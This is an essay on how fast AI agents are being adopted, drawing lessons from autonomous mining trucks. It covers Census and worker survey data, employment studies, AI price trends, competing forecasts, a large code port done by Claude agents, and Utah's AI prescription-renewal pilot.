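It took about eighteen years for 4% of the world's mining trucks to become autonomous or autonomous-ready. American firms seem to have adopted AI far faster, though the two figures measure different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper that draws on a Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function about three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A firm can count as an AI user if one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot, while a driverless truck takes over nearly all of a driver's job.

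People who quote AI adoption figures often confuse four things: access to AI, regular use of it, delegation of whole tasks to it, and changes in output or staffing. AI agents are meant to take on whole tasks, carrying out many steps with software tools and little supervision. A company can give every employee a chatbot while agents do almost none of its work.

### Access by industry and firm size

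The U.S. Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of firms whether they use AI in any business function, and publishes results every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms answering yes at 17–20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. A yes shows that somebody at the firm has access to AI, but not how much they use it.

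Weighting firms by number of employees raises the working paper's figure from 18% to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. The table combines the paper's figures for very large firms with a summary of the Bureau's data through May from the website Your AI Reference (2026).

| Firms | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 19.8% | Your AI Reference |
| Four or fewer employees | below 20% | Your AI Reference |
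| 100–249 employees | 32% | Your AI Reference |
| 250 or more employees | 37% | Your AI Reference |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | Your AI Reference |
| Information (software, media, telecoms) | 39.7% | Your AI Reference |
| Very large firms in information, professional services and finance | 50–60% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |

Wholesalers' AI adoption rate is below the national average, according to Distribution Strategy's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). Among firms with fewer than 20 workers, adoption hardly changed between December and May. In August, Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charted the same survey and still showed a gap, with adoption at about a fifth among the smallest firms and more than a third among the largest.

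The survey is a poor guide to growth over a longer period. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that at the start of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that the actual rate matched their plans by the end of June. The apparent doubling of adoption by the winter is harder to interpret, because in November 2025 the Bureau changed its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. That change would have raised the figure even if no firm had changed its use of AI.

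Adoption has grown modestly since the new question was introduced. Firms that answered over the winter expected it to reach 22% within six months. By early May it had risen by about half the expected increase, though some of those firms still had a couple of months left in their six-month forecast.

### Regular use

Surveys of workers give higher figures than surveys of firms. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, up from 33% in August 2024. The share of adults using it outside work rose from 36% to 50%.

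If only 32% of employees work at firms that report using AI, at least 9% of workers must use it at firms that don't report it, even if everyone at the reporting firms uses it. The surveys cover somewhat different groups, so the true figure may be lower. Still, some people probably use chatbots without telling their employer, and the manager who fills in the Census form may not know what everyone does.

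A worker who uses AI once a week counts the same as one who uses it all day. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which draws on the same survey of workers, estimated that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all work hours. Near-daily use has since more than doubled, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, nearly four times the Census figure, but the executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week on average. Most American firms are tiny, so a sample with more medium-sized and large firms would show higher adoption. The wording of the question probably also affects the result.

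### Whole tasks handed to agents

Measuring how often people let AI do a whole task is much harder. The best evidence comes from AI companies, which can see how customers use their products. In 2025 Anthropic compared people who use its Claude models through a website or app with businesses that connect their own software directly to the models. The businesses were significantly more likely to have Claude do a whole task rather than work through it with a person.

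Use was also narrow. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use on Claude's website and app in November 2025, up from 23% in the previous edition of the index. Use also became more concentrated among business customers. The Census working paper found that 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

Anthropic (2026) changed its methods in June to publish more detailed data and to classify what each conversation produces. It groups ordinary chats with those in Cowork, a product that lets Claude carry out office tasks, so the combined total is not a count of work done by agents. Because these reports cover only Anthropic's customers, they can show what Claude's users delegate, but not what share of firms delegate anything.

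Spending suggests that software developers are well ahead of everyone else in adopting AI agents. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early 2026. Developers can test an agent's code by running it, which makes delegating code less risky than delegating, say, legal advice.

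Some of the largest numbers describe how many agents could run rather than how many do. Epoch AI estimates that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes they all run on cheap models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also lists an estimate that the computing capacity available for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Neither figure shows whether anyone has useful work for the agents to do.

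Agents can now work for long periods on some tasks. In May 2026 Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. They and their co-authors still accepted the project as further evidence that agents can make progress on certain tasks for a very long time without getting stuck.

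Doing a job to an employer's satisfaction is harder. In November Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. A company could still use such a model by having people correct its work, but this would save much less labour than handing over the whole task.

### Changes in output

The best-documented change in output is at Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed surveys, staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous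 pace. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw that evidence, so the finding is more credible than a company's own claim, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

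Other software teams may be gaining less. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, which found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. If reviewers were already busy, writing code faster would only leave more of it waiting for review.

The effects on the American economy are even harder to see. The Federal Reserve staff review *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. It also found that productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but mostly before generative AI could have had much effect. The staff completed most of the analysis in June, so it largely misses the second half of 2026.

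### Studies of employment

Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on jobs so far as small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of effects on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the transition to come later.

The best-known evidence of harm is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first released in August 2025. They used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed after late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The comparison accounts for shocks that affect a whole firm, such as a drop in sales, but a fall in demand for one occupation across many firms could still look like an effect of AI. For example, technology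 companies cut back on hiring programmers after a pandemic hiring boom.

Humlum and Vestergaard reached a different result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also from 2025. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their time on average, but chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours through 2024. The data were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 1%.

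Both studies could be right. The Danish one averages over workers of all ages, while the American one finds harm only among the youngest. An employer that stops hiring juniors doesn't reduce its existing workers' pay or hours, just as a mine can cut driving jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled. Denmark and the United States also have different labour markets. A closer test would compare young Danes entering the same occupations before and after 2022.

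In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% of firms said AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The surveyed firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, a small cut compared with ordinary staff turnover.

These studies mostly measure the effects of chatbots. The Danish records end before coding agents became popular, and the first version of the American study covers only the beginning of their spread. So the results show that cheap access to chatbots did not quickly reduce total employment, but they are weak evidence about what capable agents will do.

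### The falling price of AI

Agents are also becoming cheaper to run. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years.

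For example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model scored as well for four hundredths of a cent a question. Costs fell more slowly for games, at 7 to 10-fold a year, and faster for mathematics, at 16 to 19-fold. The decline also slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

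Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. All of these estimates show prices falling, but a forecaster who needs a single rate should choose one measured on tasks like those the agent will do.

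A 13-fold fall in the price of AI reduces the cost of a task by much less if most of that cost is human labor. In an invented example, a task costs $100, of which $10 pays for the AI and $90 pays a person to set it up and check the result. After a year the AI costs 77 cents, but the whole task still costs almost $91. Most of the remaining saving must come from less checking, which depends on how reliable the agent is.

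Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Their estimate tracks the cost of a fixed level of performance, so a company that always buys the newest model may not pay any less. Investors may also be covering some of the cost, as they did when EACON sold haulage in China almost at cost.

### How long earlier technologies took

Forecasters who expect slow change often start from history. The most widely used study, Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster.

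Records of a technology's first use are rare, so Comin and Hobijn estimated when each country adopted it from later data on how much the country used it. They could separate a late start from low use because the two affect the shape of the growth curve differently. They did this by fitting an economic model, so the estimated dates depend on that model.

The 45-year lag is the time from a technology's invention to its adoption in a country, not to its use by most of that country's firms. For AI, that lag was very short in most countries because anyone with an internet connection could try a chatbot. Comin and Mestieri later found that the lags of rich and poor countries had converged, while the gap in how intensively they used each technology had widened. Early access to AI is therefore a weak guide to how much work it will eventually do.

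The spread of electric motors is a closer guide to what happens inside a firm. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David wrote that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and about half by 1920. Early adopters often replaced a steam engine with one big motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines to suit the flow of work. Owners were reluctant to do this while their old buildings and equipment were still usable.

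AI may spread faster. Anthropic's *Economic Index* finds that early AI adoption, like that of twentieth-century technologies, is concentrated in a few places and tasks, but is happening faster and more intensely. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, although the worker surveys also show fast early use. David's example mostly concerns the later stage, when firms have to reorganise, and there is little evidence yet on how quickly firms using AI will do that.

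### Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, and predicted that its transformative effects would be "slow (on the timescale of decades)" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

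They divide the process into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates with programming in the slides *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters use those products to make simple apps. Eventually people and institutions adapt, for example by having software made for each user. Progress in the laboratory directly speeds up only the first stage. The others depend on product design, regulation and changes to work.

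Safety requirements can slow the later stages even when a product works. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They think such delays might be reduced, and want researchers to find out whether drug testing could safely be made faster.

That article, from November 2026, is their latest statement. They now expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will set the pace of change in society. They also describe a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. They had leading agents write AI research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

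The small effects on jobs and productivity fit their forecast so far. But twenty months is too short to confirm a forecast that spans decades, and the forecasters who expect faster change did not predict large economy-wide effects by 2026 either. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, also makes an exception for a future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. METR's report could be early evidence of a discontinuity, or it could show only that AI is improving quickly at checkable tasks, which provide much of METR's evidence.

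### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects self-improvement to matter much sooner, as AI agents speed up AI research and so produce better agents, which speed it up further. In *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Human organisations can do less to slow this process at first because it happens inside a few companies eager to use their own products.

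In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo reviewed their own predictions and found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They calculated that at this pace the rise to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, as more data came in, they raised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

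Their forecasts have moved a great deal during 2026:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 |

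*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, described only a slight change. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) described a large one in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's report. They calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution, which puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of this much acceleration by November had been less than 4%.

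They define a superhuman AI researcher as the point where a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the best human researchers with no AI. Several simple extrapolations put this between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extends the recent rate of progress, and another extends the growth in the speedup that staff report from AI. When they adjust their full model to match METR's estimate, its median forecast is February 2027.

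Cotra (2026) reads METR's report similarly in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly double the fastest pace it sustained before AI helped much. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The extrapolations rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. Much of that evidence comes from one company, and METR's estimates for that company range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. The forecast moved by about a year in three months and could easily move back. But the group's prediction can be tested, because it will be clearly wrong if no such researcher exists by the end of 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown, which the prediction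 excludes.

That would still be a prediction about what AI can do. A model able to automate all white-collar work would not do so until companies gave it access, responsibility and a place in their procedures. The forecasters who expect rapid change think sufficiently capable AI would help overcome those obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues think this view often ignores the obstacles.

### Brynjolfsson and the delayed gains

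Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, expects large gains from AI but a delay before they appear in the statistics. He, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to retrain people, redesign processes and try new products. National accounts record the money and hours spent on this work but miss most of the know-how it creates, so measured productivity growth is too low at first. Later the know-how raises output without being counted as an input, and measured growth is too high.

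The delay can be substantial. Rock, Syverson and Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official figure if the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software had been counted. But an early J-curve is hard to tell apart from a technology that doesn't work well, because both involve heavy spending and little measured gain. Records of what firms spend on reorganising would help distinguish them.

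Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year through the 2020s. Faster growth in recent years has helped him. But if Carollo and colleagues are right that the increase mostly began before generative AI, he could win without AI being the main reason.

His latest view on jobs is fairly optimistic. In August 2026 he told the Washington Post that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). He still expects AI to affect entry-level jobs, in line with his payroll study.

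Economists also disagree about how large the gains will be once they arrive. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two forecasts from 2024, by Daron Acemoglu and by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that use the same formula. In simplified form it is

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu's inputs give a total gain of about 0.7% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. The share of tasks depends on what AI can do and on how many firms will find it worth using within the decade. Acemoglu assumed that firms could profitably automate only about 23% of the exposed tasks in that time. Doubling that share would double the forecast gain, even if the models became no more capable.

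## Which findings from mining carry over to AI agents

Forecasts like Acemoglu's need an estimate of how much work firms will find worth automating within ten years. Mining offers evidence on this because it shows what happened after a product worked. But a delay at the mines is evidence about AI agents only if offices face the same cause. Offices don't have to buy trucks, but the time it takes to rearrange work around a new system may matter just as much there.

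### From prototype to product

Caterpillar's trucks could drive themselves around a quarry about two decades before the company sold any. A product has to work every day for people who didn't build it, alongside everything else on the site, and not just for its own engineers on a course they know.

AI agents show a similar gap. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in regular or pilot use. In 68% of these systems, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, while research prototypes ran for many more. The teams made their agents dependable by narrowing the job, and 16 of the 20 interviewed set the sequence of tasks in advance. Mines similarly narrowed the job of their autonomous trucks, which don't choose what to dig or where to take it.

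The study ended in November 2025, and agents can now handle much longer tasks, so the limits are probably looser today. But each new model can reopen part of the gap. One team had to keep old models running alongside new ones because upgrading broke working agents.

The delay between a demonstration and a dependable product carries over from mining to AI agents, but it has been much shorter for agents. Builders had agents at work in 26 fields within three years of ChatGPT's release, because the networks, computers and customers already existed. Mining's two decades are therefore a poor guide to how long the delay will be.

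### The cost and life of machines

A company that has just paid $4 million for a truck has good reason to keep it until it wears out. This helped slow Rio Tinto's rollout while it was buying few new trucks.

An office can give work to an AI agent without scrapping anything comparable to mining equipment. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said the running costs were negligible compared with the cost of the experts who would otherwise do the work. The computers are expensive, but AI companies own them and rent them to customers, much as EACON let Chinese mines pay by the cubic metre.

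Renting also makes it easier to change supplier. Fortescue still uses its first supplier, Caterpillar, which announced in March 2026 that the agreement had been renewed for three of Fortescue's mining operations. Half of the teams in the agent study already combined several models, which should make each model easier to replace.

Old software is the closest office equivalent of an old truck. Five of the 20 teams said that connecting an agent to existing systems, with their security and compliance rules, limited what it could do or where they could use it. Agents may make old software cheaper to replace, so this delay could shrink as they improve. Most of mining's capital delay therefore doesn't apply to agents.

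### Reorganisation at each site

Every mine conversion took at least about a year and a half, even with an experienced supplier, because each site needed its own preparation. Agents need local preparation too. Someone has to give them access to the right records, decide what they may change, and take responsibility for the results. Pan and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 teams had written their own software to run their agents, partly to fit their company's systems and data. Teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling examples to test their agents on. A team that built voice agents had to adapt the tools and dialogue for each client.

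Caterpillar's chief technology officer, Jaime Mineart, draws a similar lesson from the company's move into quarries. In *Cat® Autonomy Solutions* (January 2026), Mineart says the company put a team on site at Luck Stone to work on "people, process and technology" before it deployed the trucks. Caterpillar also says a fully autonomous site takes time, money and a change in customers' mindset. It expects construction to be much more complex than quarrying because every site and schedule is different.

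Mineart spoke about this again in September, when Caterpillar (2026) announced a partnership with FieldAI to bring AI to factories and worksites. Mineart said the future of Caterpillar's industries depends on "how effectively we combine human expertise with AI-powered machines".

Both statements extend the mining experience to other machines, and neither is about office software. Caterpillar also benefits if customers think preparation is important, because it sells both the machines and help preparing for them. Luck Stone's slow start still supports that claim.

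The need for local reorganisation probably carries over to AI agents more fully than any other finding from mining, but how long it will take is much less certain. An office doesn't have to dig tunnels or widen roads, so the minimum time could be well under a year and a half.

### A controlled setting, tested on software

An autonomous zone limits what a truck can hit and lets the control system stop the truck when something is wrong. Programmers can easily give an agent both kinds of protection. They can run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where mistakes do little harm, and use automatic tests to check whether its code works. If a controlled setting matters as much for agents as it did for trucks, agents should do unusually well at programming.

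*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a case where they did. Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that were making Bun crash. In May 2026 he completed the port in 11 days, supervising up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once.

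Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. The agents translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the changes and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In further rounds, the agents fixed compiler errors and then failing tests, until Bun passed its whole test suite on six platforms.

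That suite had about 60,000 tests containing more than a million checks. Because Bun's developers had written it in TypeScript, a third language, it could test the Rust version just as it had tested the Zig one.

Like autonomous mining equipment, the agents needed restrictions. Within minutes of the full run starting, some of them were interfering with one another's work, and Sumner had to bar them from using the commands that caused this. Some of Bun's stress tests used so much of the machine's resources that it crashed several times, even after Sumner had isolated them.

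The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model that wasn't yet public, so this was close to the best result possible at the time.

There is some outside evidence that the port works. The developer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in an installed copy of Anthropic's coding agent, which suggests that millions of devices were already running the new version. Prisma, a software company, found that the port behaved better than the stable release it had been testing.

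The port still needed work after it passed its many tests. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, or things that worked before the port and then broke. In one, a line of code ran in the developers' test builds but was missing from the release build. Prisma warned that people still had to audit the riskier code and review the translation. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, but the latest stable release was still the old version when Willison checked on 19 July. By then the checking had lasted six times as long as the porting. Bun has since released the port as version 1.4.

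The test suite also took five years to build, and few offices have anything like it for contracts or insurance claims. Pan and colleagues call coding rare in this respect. The builders of an AI insurance agent learned of its mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

A medical mistake can do serious harm and may take weeks to appear. Utah agreed on 6 January 2026 to let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew routine prescriptions, according to the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026).

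ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how a chatbot asks patients about their medication and medical history and the system looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. The system then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the patient to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic limited renewals to 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.

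This setting is also controlled, partly by law. A 2024 law lets Utah temporarily waive particular rules so that companies can test AI under supervision (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). But the pilot has no equivalent of Bun's test suite. If the AI misses a dangerous combination of drugs, the patient may fall ill much later, and perhaps nobody will connect the illness with the renewal.

Doctors therefore checked the orders. In July, six months after the agreement, they were still reviewing every one, though Doctronic expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon. Early state data reported by TechTarget show that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. The doctors who reviewed its recommendations mostly agreed with them. Their agreement is encouraging, but a doctor who sees the same incomplete medical history as the AI may make the same mistake.

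The labour saving also depends on whether doctors still have to check every request. While they do, all 100 out of 100 requests need a doctor's attention. If the reviews end and the proportions in these figures stay the same, only 28 will. Even if Doctronic made its model much more accurate, it would save none of this work until somebody decided that the reviews could stop.

Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the program. The board's head told ABC News that they had first heard of it from news reports. Utah went ahead. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October, Legion, Nolla and August AI were also running pilots and two health systems had signed on. So trials spread quickly even though the AI took over work slowly.

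AI agents also need a controlled setting, but the difficulty in providing one is different. At a mine, much of the cost comes from separating machines from people. A sandbox for an agent is cheap, but most office work lacks a quick and trustworthy way to check the result. Agents should therefore take over work fastest where a computer can check it and a person can undo it, not simply where wages are high.

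### The advantage of large users

Driverless trucks paid off first at big mines because a network and control room cost about the same for 10 trucks as for 50. A custom AI agent also has a fixed cost. If building and testing one costs $300,000 and it saves $5,000 a year for each employee (both figures are assumed), a firm with 10 employees recovers the cost in six years, while a firm with 500 recovers it in about six weeks. An AI subscription has no such fixed cost, so a firm of four people can start using one today.

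The Census Bureau's finding that large firms are more likely to use AI fits this explanation but does little to confirm it. If each worker independently had a 1% chance of using AI in a way the firm reports, and a firm counted as a user when at least one worker did, 4% of firms with four workers would count, compared with 92% of firms with 250. Differences in size alone could therefore produce a larger gap than the real one, without any fixed costs.

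Suppliers can also spread the fixed cost over many small customers by selling a finished product, as Applied Intuition hopes to do with quarries. Large users will probably keep their advantage where an agent has to fit one company's own systems, but lose much of it where thousands of firms do a task in much the same way.

### Faster adoption by latecomers

CiDi developed its mining system quickly because it could build on others' work. Latecomers to AI have an even better starting point. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 relied on leading commercial models, and 14 used models without further training. A newcomer can rent the same model as the industry leader on the same day, often for less than the leader first paid.

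Rules can also spread from one place to another. ABC News reports that Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI too, and lawmakers in several other states have proposed licensing AI medical services.

Mines that started late saved less time on site than late-starting suppliers saved in development. Firms that adopt agents late will probably also save less time on reorganising their work than on the technology. Comparing how long early and late adopters in the same industry take to hand the same task over to agents would be a good test of this.

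### Growth that hides lost jobs

Total employment in mining held up while driving jobs disappeared, largely because companies produced more. Higher output from agents could hide job losses in the same way, but losses can also look larger than they are when agents do work that nobody would otherwise have done. Sumner says Bun's team would never have done the port by hand. An estimate of the labour it saved would still include three engineers for a year, although nobody lost a job.

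*Truck drivers and automation* (Bratanova, Mason and colleagues, 2025), a study by Australia's national science agency, cites the example of bank tellers. Cash machines took over part of their work, but the number of tellers rose because banks opened more branches. The study also concludes from mining and agriculture that new jobs can offset those lost, but that the new jobs may be fewer and require more skill.

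Workers displaced by AI agents may be harder to redeploy than mine truck drivers were. Freeport could move drivers at Bagdad onto shovels because shovels still needed operators. Bratanova and colleagues recommend operating earthmoving machinery as one of the best alternative jobs for Australian truck drivers, but the future autonomous construction fleet that Caterpillar presented in January 2026 includes a bulldozer, a loader and an excavator. One AI model can work on bookkeeping, customer service and programming, so a displaced office worker's next job may also be exposed to automation.

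The warning about statistics therefore applies to AI agents too, but the reassuring record of redeployment may not. Data on hiring by occupation, including agency and contract workers, should show the effects of agents sooner than total employment does.

### Over-trust by supervisors

At the mines, some drivers may have learned to cut in front of autonomous trucks because the trucks always stopped. People tend to stop looking for failures they rarely see, and this should also apply to anyone supervising an AI agent.

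*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors just by reviewing its output, so they also need to supervise the agent while it works. Yet Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the deployed systems they studied relied on human evaluation, making it the most common check.

The volume of work makes this harder. The Bun port added just over a million lines of code. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one engineer would need about 2,000 hours to read them, or roughly a working year. Sumner read a lot of the code but also checked that the reviewing agents were finding real faults. Checking the reviewing agents makes it possible to supervise a very large job, but the supervisor then has to trust them to catch other agents' mistakes.

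Over-trust is probably a bigger problem with agents than with trucks, though usually a less dangerous one. A truck that detects an obstacle stops where everyone can see it, while an agent's wrong answer can look as complete as a right one. Utah could measure the problem by including some requests that doctors should refuse and counting how many they approve. Some teams in the agent study already have experts check a random sample of the answers their systems rate as reliable.

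### Splitting mining's lag into parts

A rough calculation shows how much difference cheap software might make. Rio Tinto took about 14 years from its first driverless trucks to automate half of its Pilbara fleet. Suppose technical work took three of those years, since the first trial alone lasted two and a half. The other 11 would then have gone on capital delays, such as waiting for trucks to wear out, and on reorganising mines one at a time.

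Nobody has measured how those 11 years divide between the capital and organisational parts, so the table uses two assumed splits. It cuts the capital part by 90%, because software is cheap to copy and replace. The last row also halves the organisational part, in case agents can do much of their own installation. The dates assume that commercial use of agents began at the start of 2025.

| | More capital delay | More organisational delay |
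|---|---|---|
| Technical part | 3 years | 3 years |
| Capital part | 7 years | 4 years |
| Organisational part | 4 years | 7 years |
| **Lag as in mining** | **14 years (2039)** | **14 years (2039)** |
| **Capital part cut by 90%** | **7.7 years (2032)** | **10.4 years (2035)** |
| **Organisational part also halved** | **5.7 years (2030)** | **6.9 years (2031)** |

These dates are when agents would do half of the suitable work at one large, early-adopting company, so the economy as a whole would take longer. Cheap software alone brings the date forward by about four to six years. Even with no capital delay, the technical and organisational parts together would have to shrink by 57% in the first split and 70% in the second for agents to reach the halfway point by the start of 2028.

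The choice of company affects the result about as much as the price of the machines does. Fortescue, which also used expensive trucks, automated most of its fleet in at most eight years. If every part of the lag shrinks in proportion to Fortescue's shorter timeline, the estimates of 7.7 and 10.4 years fall to 4.4 and 5.9. The calculation also assumes that the parts happen one after another, whereas real mines did some of the work at the same time.

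### Objections to the comparison

Even these shorter lags could be too long, because agents differ from trucks in two ways. A haul truck only moves rock, but the same model can work in every department, so a company may be able to reuse what it learns from its first project. A working process is also nearly free to copy. Once Sumner's process worked on three files, the agents could apply it to the other 1,445, while Rio Tinto had to fit equipment to every truck.

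Agents may also help organisations deploy them, which matters mainly because reorganisation causes much of the delay that remains once capital is cheap. During the Bun port, Claude wrote the guide that other copies followed, and it changed their instructions when Sumner pointed out a problem. But Sumner had the authority to change anything in the project and to accept the result. An agent could draft a safety plan for Utah's pilot, but it couldn't decide whether the medical board should have a veto.

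People who expect slower change can point out that offices lack the single owner a mine has. Utah's pilot, for example, involves a company, two state agencies, a medical board and pharmacies, and some experts think it also needs approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration.

Offices also lack a measure of output as clear as tonnes of rock. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 39% of teams had compared their agent with existing software or human workers, and 26% said there was no meaningful comparison. A manager who can't tell whether an agent does better than the old process has little reason to reorganise a department around it. Much office work also isn't closed to outsiders as a mine is, since 40% of the agents mainly served outside customers. If these differences dominate, the organisational delay will probably be longer in offices than it was in mining. But employees can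 start using AI before their company reorganises, and many already have.

Mining is also a weak basis for estimating a general rate of adoption, because it is a single industry and was chosen for having automated early. Its conditions were unusually favourable, so its record probably overstates how fast other industries can adopt heavy autonomous machines. It could still understate how fast they can adopt software.

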